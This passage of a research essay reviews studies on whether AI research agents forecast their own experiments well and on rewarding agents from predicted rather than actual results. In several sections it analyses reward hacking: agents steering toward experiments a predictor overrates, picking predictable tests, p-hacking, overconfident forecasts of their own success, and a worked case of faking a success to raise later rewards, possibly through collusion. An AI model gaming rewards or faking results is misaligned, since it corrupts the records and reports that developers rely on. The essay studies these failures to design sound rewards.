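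Simulated data can supply such a list. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent receives a dataset and an outcome and has to find several relationships that the researchers already know. When the best agent missed a relationship, it had usually identified a relevant variable. It had more trouble working out where to search next and exactly how the relationship behaved. A plan frozen as soon as the agent names a variable could therefore miss many more relationships than one frozen after exploration. Running the benchmark with plans frozen at different points would measure this difference within a single dataset, but would not cover discoveries that lead an agent to collect different data or ask a different question.

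## How well do agents predict their own experiments?

Rewarding an agent's forecasts makes sense only if they contain information that a developer couldn't get as easily from another model. The best evidence on this comes from rTaste, in which Kanke had six models propose experiments and forecast the results before other agents ran them. Other researchers have tested related skills, such as predicting how much a change will improve a program or which of two ideas will work better.

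### The rTaste protocol

The study took place in October 2026 and had six steps:

1. Kanke picked seven papers on language technology that had come out in August or September 2026, so that agents would find little follow-up work to repeat.
2. Each model read each paper and its code, then proposed five small experiments. It did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies, in which two drafted experiments, one criticised the drafts and one settled on the final five.
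3. For each experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis, a method detailed enough for a stranger to carry out, and an event defined by a threshold.
4. The agent could no longer change the registrations. It gave the probability of each event and ranked the five experiments by how much they deserved to be pursued, knowing that all five would run.
5. Fresh copies of all six models read only the paper and the registrations, and made the same forecasts and rankings.
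6. A separate agent implemented each experiment, and software reran the code to check whether the event had happened.

This would have produced 420 experiments, but one model's provider refused requests for one paper, leaving 415. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment followed its registration and gave valid evidence. Kanke calls an experiment sound if it did both. Three AI reviewers then judged what the evidence implied about the hypothesis.

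No human checked these labels. To test the auditors, another model planted a fault in copies of ten experiments. The auditors flagged eight of the copies and none of the originals, but they often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its registration.

### Agents and fresh copies forecast equally well

The agents' average Brier score was 0.192 (lower is better). That is about a fifth lower than the 0.240 they would have scored by forecasting every event at the rate observed for the other six papers. The fresh copies did almost as well, scoring 0.198. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 in the copies' favour.

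| Model | Events that happened | Score for always forecasting that rate | Agent's score | Fresh copy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.160 | 0.120 | 0.117 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.203 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.241 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.189 | 0.214 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.206 | 0.251 | 0.247 |

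The third column compares each agent's forecasts with a constant forecast equal to that model's event rate. This is a demanding comparison because nobody knows the event rate in advance. Five of the six agents still beat the constant forecast, but GPT-6 Luna did worse.

The study's design probably explains part of why the agents did not do better than the copies, even though only the agents had read the code and searched the literature. A registration that a stranger can carry out has to include most of what the agent knows. The agents also couldn't run anything before they registered, so they had no pilot results to draw on.

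A model that reads only the registration can predict an experiment's result better than the agent that proposed it. GPT-6 Astra forecast all the experiments this way and scored 0.179, and averaging all six models' forecasts gave the same score. A developer who only wants accurate forecasts could therefore ask a strong model that had no part in the proposal.

### What passing the threshold means

Agents differed greatly in how strict a test they set. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol required a confidence bound to pass the threshold in 122 of their 140 registrations, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 5 of 135. Among sound experiments, the registered event happened in 25% of those run by the two GPT models and 52% of those run by the two Claude models.

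The label-smoothing experiment shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.125 and the threshold is 0.25. The measured average gain will pass the threshold about 98% of the time, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval will pass only about half the time. An agent that registered the average would therefore look far more successful than one that registered the lower bound, even with the same idea and data.

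The height of the threshold matters in the same way. Four experiments all supported the same hypothesis, but some met the agent's threshold and others missed it, depending on whether the agent had set it at 5 points or 8.

A missed threshold is a poor sign that an experiment failed, since half of the sound experiments that missed theirs still gave informative evidence. The reviewers also judged the evidence inconclusive in 20% of the sound experiments that met their threshold. Rewarding an agent for predicting whether an experiment will meet its threshold could therefore leave it no better at predicting whether the hypothesis is true.

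On average, about 70% of sound experiments by the four larger models produced informative evidence, versus 40% for the two smaller ones. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of them produced informative evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's. A forecast score can't detect this weakness, because an agent can correctly predict that its experiment is too noisy to pass a strict threshold.

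### Favouring experiments that are likely to pass

The agents' rankings were less impressive than their forecasts. In 38% of cases, an agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written first worked about as well, with the top-ranked experiment doing better by 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15).

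Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first. Kanke had each model list ten follow-ups to each paper without further reading, and 61% of the agents' first experiments appeared on one of these lists, compared with 35% of their fifth. The registered event happened for 47% of the first experiments and 29% of the last. So even without a reward for accurate forecasts, the agents tended to start with experiments that were more likely to come out as registered. A reward that is highest for predictable results could strengthen this tendency.

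It would also discourage some of the better work. Of the 415 experiments, 194 passed the audits and novelty checks as sound, valuable and new, and 73 of these also extended the original paper in a way reviewers considered non-obvious. Across the study, the events registered for non-obvious extensions happened less often than those registered for other experiments.

### Predicting how much a change will help

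Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models predict numerical scores rather than yes-or-no events, which makes it possible to measure how far each forecast missed. Three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, such as one to identify dog breeds. The researchers asked for improvements half of the time and for plausible changes that would make the score worse the other half. Five models then saw the program, its score and the change, and predicted the new score.

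Across the 269 usable changes, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 49% of the variation in outcomes, Claude Fable 5.1's 41% and GPT-6 Astra's 38%. Predictions from two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, explained 18% and 13%. Opus predicted the direction of the score change correctly 82% of the time and Kimi 69%. Always predicting a lower score would have been right at most 57% of the time, judging by how often the changes helped.

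Accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation in one competition and 2% in another. An agent that has predicted one kind of experiment well may therefore be almost unable to predict another kind.

For a reward, the relevant measure is how large the real change was, on average, when a model predicted a given size. By this measure, the models exaggerated. Real changes were about four-fifths as large as Opus predicted and about three-fifths as large as Kimi predicted. These ratios are the share of variation explained divided by the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted, which for Opus is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes, because an improvement of two standard deviations corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2 from Opus. However, any forecaster with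 incomplete information will appear to underestimate the largest outcomes, since nobody could have foreseen everything that made them large.

The models didn't favour their own ideas when predicting scores. When asked to propose changes that would improve the score, Fable succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi 52%. The researchers ran each change only once, so some of the apparent forecasting error is random variation in training.

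In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured that kind of variation. The models they tested predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments and could see earlier experiments from the same run. Using the last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.61 on their scale. Jaffe and Sherburn retrained 24 of the experiments nine times each and found that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

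In the same study, some agents began registering predictions without being told to. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon a run. It also seemed to use its computing time 1.38 times as efficiently, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the extra thinking could have helped in ways apart from the predictions.

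### Choosing the better of two ideas

An easier task is to predict which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,585 pairs of methods, each from a conference paper that had compared the two on at least three benchmarks. GPT-4.1, trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and allowed to consult summaries of related papers, picked the better method 77% of the time. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, scored close to 50%.

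That figure may understate the untrained models' ability to compare ideas. The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted the answer as wrong if the two replies disagreed. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so some of the untrained models' errors probably came from inconsistent replies.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language technology to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 48.9%, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, was right on 60.0%. The sample is small, and the system's lead over the majority vote is seven pairs. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent about 100 hours each testing, the system scored 63.6%, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the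 time.

Newer models do somewhat better without special training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking picked the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time, on 18,438 comparisons. Luck can't explain these results over that many comparisons, but the models still picked the worse program about two times in five.

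### Hedging and overconfidence

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that language models forecasting world events tended to stay too close to 50%, for example giving 60% when 85% would have been right. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models cautious. They correct for this with a formula that moves forecasts away from 50%, turning 60% into about 67%. But when *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the formula at a fixed strength to another set of forecasts, the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154.

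Agents that forecast their own success are more often overconfident than underconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents expected to succeed 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated forecasts. In Liu's experiment on market returns, when Claude Opus 5.5 claimed that its model would beat the historical average, it gave a mean probability of 59%, but only 41% of these claims were correct.

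In rTaste, four of the six models gave probabilities that were too high on average, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. A developer would therefore have to calibrate each model separately.

Practice alone may not fix the problem. In *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), an agent running on GLM-4.7 wrote algorithms for finding patterns in DNA. Before each test, the agent registered a range for its score, and afterwards it compared the range with the result. The score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the set-up, and when it fell outside, the agent had usually expected too high a score. The agent's forecasts didn't improve over a run, and removing the forecasting step did no measurable harm to the algorithms. The study tested one model on one task and didn't reward accurate forecasts. Smith doubts that a reward would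 help, because the agent could learn to make accurate predictions without writing better algorithms.

People also overestimate their own studies. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the leaders of newly registered trials for the probability of a significant result. In the 104 trials with known outcomes, the average forecast was 60%, but only 43% of the trials succeeded. The Brier score was 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% every time. Still, when a successful trial was paired with an unsuccessful one, the successful trial had the higher forecast about three-quarters of the time. The scores don't show that agents forecast better than people, because clinical trials and half-hour computer experiments are not equally hard to predict.

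### Are the forecasts good enough to reward?

Current forecasts are probably good enough to help a developer decide which experiments to check first, but not to serve as an agent's main reward. The raw Brier score depends too much on which events the agent registers. Rewarding only improvement over a reference forecast corrects for that, but the agents in rTaste showed almost no improvement. With the fresh copies' forecasts as the reference, the average reward would have been 0.006 per experiment, and three of the six models would have had a negative average.

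Chance variation would be much larger than a reward that small. If an agent says 50% and the reference says 40%, the agent gains 0.11 when the event happens and loses 0.09 when it doesn't. With forecasts that far apart, an 80% chance of detecting a true average advantage of 0.006 would require about 2,200 experiments, compared with about 200 for an advantage of 0.02.

Weak forecasts today don't rule out the reward, since its purpose would be to improve them, and GPT-4.1's gain from training shows that there is room to improve. But a developer should first find out whether proposing an experiment gives an agent any useful knowledge that its registration leaves out. That test needs no training. Someone other than the agent would set the thresholds, and the agent would run a small pilot of each experiment. Three forecasters would then predict the result of the full experiment:

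- the agent, which has seen the pilot
- a fresh copy that has seen the registration and the pilot results
- a fresh copy that has seen only the registration

If both forecasters with the pilot results did equally well and beat the third, the useful information would be in the pilot. The developer could then require agents to include pilot results in their registrations and leave the forecasting to an outside model. If the agent beat both copies, it would have a forecasting advantage to reward. A test of 400 experiments could detect an advantage of about 0.014 and would cost roughly $1,200 at rTaste's rate of about $3 per experiment, plus the cost of the pilots.

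Training on the reward would be worthwhile only if the agent beat the reference. The trained agent should then forecast the results of experiments based on papers it had never seen, and outside reviewers should judge how informative those experiments were. The reward would be working if the agent's advantage over the reference grew while the share of informative experiments held steady. If that share fell, the agent would have learned to choose experiments it could forecast well.

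## Can agents learn what is worth testing without being paid for results?

An agent can learn which ideas work without being rewarded for its results, though people who favor such rewards argue otherwise. The information still has to come from results, so a developer can use past ones to build a predictor, a separate model that estimates how well a proposed experiment will turn out. The developer then rewards the agent based on that estimate before the experiment runs, so the reward is the same whether the experiment succeeds or fails. Several groups built parts of this arrangement in 2026, mostly to save computing power.

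### What past results add to a prediction

A research world model predicts what a proposed change will do in a given research setting. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine settings, which cover how language models are trained and how fast they run. Each record gives the setting, the change and the measured gain over a standard version. The predictor, Claude Opus 5, had no special training and read the records in its prompt.

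Wang and colleagues compared the predicted order of new changes with the real order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other settings helped less, raising it from 0.63 to 0.73 in five settings that involved training a model from scratch. In one setting, increasing the reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. This supports one argument for rewarding results, that knowing what works comes largely from seeing what has worked.

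The predictor then chose which experiments to run. In each of eight rounds, 16 new changes became available and it picked three. Starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8% over a predictor that started with none, and starting with 244 from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The comparison predictor could still learn from its own choices, which may be why these improvements seem modest compared with the correlations. The percentages are averages over five searches that drew on the same pool of 231 changes, so another pool could give quite different figures. The 24 experiments in each search also do not include the work of producing the initial records.

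*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit when a predictor chose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The average score on a research benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilots.

Training can also teach a small model to judge ideas. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. The model reads a benchmark's goal and descriptions of two ideas, with results removed, and picks the idea that scored higher. As in Wen and colleagues' test, guessing scores 25%. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 20% to 77%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.

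Much of that skill seems tied to familiar benchmarks. Mule and colleagues split each leaderboard's ideas between training and test sets, so the model had usually trained on other entries for the same benchmark. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, it scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. Most trained versions also favoured the newer idea on the easiest pairs, and one gave as a reason that an idea was "more recent" when the description gave no date. Mule and colleagues did not test whether the model helps a research system choose better experiments.

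### Training on predicted gains

Choosing an idea from a list is easier than coming up with one. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. They estimated that rewarding it for real results would take 25,600 training runs and cost more than $16 million. They instead rewarded it for gains predicted by GPT-6 Sol, which had 100 real experiments in its prompt.

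If ĝ is the predicted gain and τ is a scale for the task, based on the noise between runs and the spread of predictions, the basic reward is

r = ĝ/τ, limited to the range from −6 to 6.

With τ = 0.002, a predicted gain of 0.006 scores 3, and a predicted gain of 0.05 scores 6, the limit, instead of 25. The limit keeps a few extreme predictions from dominating training. The model makes eight proposals at a time, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Less common kinds of change get a small bonus. A proposal that repeats an earlier experiment scores below every valid one, and a proposal that nobody could implement scores −6.

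Training against a fixed predictor eventually failed. At first, the predictor ranked 72% of pairs of proposals correctly, but by the end of a longer run it ranked only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance. Training had steered the model toward proposals that the predictor overrated. For one family of models, the predictor wrongly forecast a gain from changing how much text the network processes per update. The share of the model's proposals for that family that made this change rose from about 30% to 79%.

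Lin and colleagues limited this by pausing training three times to run a total of 100 proposals from among those the predictor rated highest at the time, and adding the results to its prompt. The first batch included seven versions of the overrated change, five of which did harm. The predictor then rated the change lower, and the change's share of proposals fell to 8%. With these updates, the predictor still ordered 61% of pairs correctly at the end of the longer run. Running randomly chosen proposals instead worked much less well, because it often missed the mistakes that training was about to reinforce.

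On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained model's proposals improved text prediction by an average of 0.017 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error). The untrained model's proposals made it worse by 0.008, and those from GPT-6 Sol with 300 real records in its prompt improved it by 0.006. However, the trained model beat GPT-6 Sol with records in only 52% of the situations tested, and much of its average lead came from one family of models. Of the trained model's proposals, 39% made predictions worse.

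Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 114 proposals that had actually succeeded, and its new proposals got worse. This is a poor test of rewarding results, because copying about a hundred successes is very different from reinforcement learning on thousands of them.

### Paying before the result exists

These studies suggest a way to reward a research agent:

1. The agent registers a proposal.
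2. A predictor that has seen only earlier results estimates the proposal's value, and software fixes the reward.
3. A separate agent runs some of the proposals, following their registered plans.
4. Software adds every result, including the nulls, to the records that the predictor will use for later proposals.

In the earlier example, this reward would steer the agent toward changes to training data and away from new activation functions. But the agent would earn nothing on that experiment by turning a null result into a success.

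Faking a success could still raise an agent's later rewards. Suppose the predictor averages the results for each kind of experiment and has 50 records of one kind. Changing the next result from a null to a success raises the estimate for the following proposal by 1/51, the one after that by 1/52, and so on. An agent that will make 25 more proposals of that kind gains about 0.4 in total, compared with 1 under the direct reward for success that this scheme replaces. With 200 more proposals it gains about 1.6, which is more than the direct reward would give. Ordinary training would not reinforce faking if it credited each proposal only with its own reward, but an agent that plans ahead could work out the benefit. Scoring each agent only on results that others produced removes the gain, unless the agents collude.

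The nearest thing to a comparison of reward schemes comes from Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*. They trained agents to solve machine-learning competitions and scored them by their average percentile on the human leaderboards. For the larger agent, the results on two sets of new competitions were:

| Reward in training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
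|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real scores | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predicted scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predicted scores, with real ones for about 10% of groups | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Predictions alone produced 71% of the improvement that real scores did on the first set and 56% on the second, with less than a third of the computing. So an agent can learn a good deal from a reward that does not depend on its own results. The mixed scheme did best, but it is not result-blind, because it rewards real scores in a tenth of the groups. Lin and colleagues' method avoids this by using real runs only to inform the predictor.

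However, the competitions leave out the hardest part of research, because somebody else had chosen the question and the predictor read a finished solution instead of a proposal. Outside software also computed the real scores, so agents rewarded for results had little opportunity to p-hack.

### False results in the records

A predictor needs accurate records to make accurate predictions. In the same example, if agents reported the best of 20 analyses, the predictor would rate activation functions almost as promising as training data. A reward based on predictions therefore needs preregistration, or something that does the same job, to keep selective reporting from distorting the records.

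Honestly reported results can also mislead. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with randomly chosen runs, one change to a model's attention mechanism happened to help on the task where they tried it. The predictor began to favour the change, which came to make up 53% of the trained model's proposals for new tasks in that family. On those tasks the change did harm on average, so a single record turned the family's average gain into a loss.

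Repeating promising runs would catch some of these flukes. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, runs that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.005 bits per byte. If an agent tries 16 changes once each and none has any effect, the best will still appear to improve the result by about 0.01 bits per byte.

False nulls are harder to correct than overrated ideas. Running the highest-rated proposals exposes ideas that the predictor overrates, but an idea that failed because of a bug gets a low rating and little reward, so it may never be run again. A developer could set aside a few runs for low-rated ideas, though most would be wasted. Training the agent for longer won't help, because a consistent error in the predictor limits what the agent can achieve, as Yang and colleagues' analysis shows.

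### Safe extensions of known work

Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both had their predictors estimate the median gain, the value that the real gain is equally likely to be above or below. This discourages long shots. Suppose one change is certain to gain 0.002, and another has a 10% chance of gaining 0.1 and otherwise does nothing. The long shot's average gain is five times larger, but its median gain is zero, so an agent rewarded for predicted medians will propose the safe change. The limit on rewards has a similar effect, because a gain of 20 times the scale gets no more reward than a gain of six times the scale.

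The trained model did settle on known techniques. In one family, the share of its proposals that used a single type of optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights) rose from 7% to 78%. That optimiser helped in 93% of the new proposals that used it, but it already existed. Lin and colleagues had also restricted the model to recipe settings drawn from a library of known mechanisms, so the experiment can't show whether new ideas would earn a reward based on predicted gains. Within those limits, the trained model's best of four proposals gained 0.023 bits per byte, twice as much as the untrained model's best. Si and colleagues' reward for real results had raised the average but not the best.

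A predictor could instead estimate the whole range of possible gains, and the developer could reward the mean or the chance of a very large gain. But the predictor would be least reliable for rare successes, because it would have seen few of them, and an agent could exploit its errors. Wang and colleagues leave open how to weigh an immediate improvement against knowledge that helps later decisions. Rewarding the expected change in a forecast would favour knowledge, and the software could still compute that reward before the run.

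Citations offer a broader measure of value than a benchmark score. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, trained a predictor of citations on one set of computer science papers, then used it to reward a model that proposed ideas for the research goals of a different set. In comparisons with published ideas, the share of its ideas rated as impactful rose from 31% to 52%. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses a judge trained on citations as the reward. Under either scheme, the agent can't increase its reward by faking a result, but citations are not result-blind. Articles with more positive findings tend to be cited more, so the predictor may teach agents to prefer hypotheses that will probably be confirmed. Agents already produce less novel work than people, and this preference could make their work even less novel.

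### Good designs for weak questions

When an agent predicts what will lower prediction error, somebody has already decided that lower error matters. The agent only has to find ways to achieve it, and choosing which question to study may be a different skill.

Hall and Myers (2026) tested this in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* with SnyderBench, named after the political scientist Jim Snyder. They showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers and asked each model 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

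GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, but almost every model released since January 2026 has beaten Snyder's published designs. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a news report on the test, GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half of those on questions. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 clearly did better than Snyder on questions.

The gap suggests that the two skills can develop separately, and Jaffe and Sherburn provide some indirect support for this. Given a fixed research problem, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score while using less than half as much compute for experiments. Their test doesn't cover choosing the problem, though.

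The evidence is weaker for questions than for designs, because Hall and Myers's human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a political science question may not be a meaningful target. But if the grades were pure noise, every model would win about half the time. The models scored lower, which suggests some shared preference, perhaps among the AI graders. That preference may not reflect what people would learn from a study. The comparison was also hard, because Snyder's papers had already proved influential.

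People can agree more when they discuss their reasons. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared AI safety proposals, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments the researchers felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model they report, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

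If designing a study and choosing its question are separate skills, rewarding agents for rubric-graded plans will mostly improve their designs. Agents can learn from past results which hypotheses are likely to be confirmed. But people have to judge how much a confirmed hypothesis would matter, either directly or through a measure they have chosen, whether or not the reward depends on results.

### A comparison at equal compute

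To settle the disagreement, a developer could train copies of one model under different rewards and give each scheme the same total computing budget:

| Scheme | What the agent earns or receives |
|---|---|
| Results | A reward when its finding passes one fixed test on new data |
| Predicted value | A reward equal to the predictor's estimate before the run |
| Design | A reward for the plan, from a grader that sees no past results |
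| Records only | No training, but past results in its prompt |

The budget should cover everything, including training, predictions and the experiments that supply the first records. The experiments also need to be cheap. Lin and colleagues spent about $56,000 and obtained roughly 24,600 predicted rewards, but the same money would have bought fewer than 300 of their real runs. At those prices, rewarding results would do worse simply because the budget would buy too few rewards. With networks that train in seconds, real runs could supply thousands of rewards, and the comparison would reveal more about what agents learn from them.

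Agents in every scheme should run and analyse their own experiments during training, so that those rewarded for results can p-hack. The predictor would score each agent only on other agents' results. After training, all the agents would propose experiments in research settings that the records don't cover, and outsiders who don't know the schemes would run the proposals with fresh seeds. They should count the confirmed gains, record the largest, and check how many of the successful proposals were of a kind missing from the records.

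If agents rewarded for predicted value matched agents rewarded for results on all three measures, there would be little reason to reward results. If agents rewarded for results made more of the discoveries that nothing in the records pointed to, supporters of rewarding results would be right that predicted value can't replace actual results. And if untrained agents did just as well by reading the records, developers could share past results with their agents and keep the reward blind to new ones.
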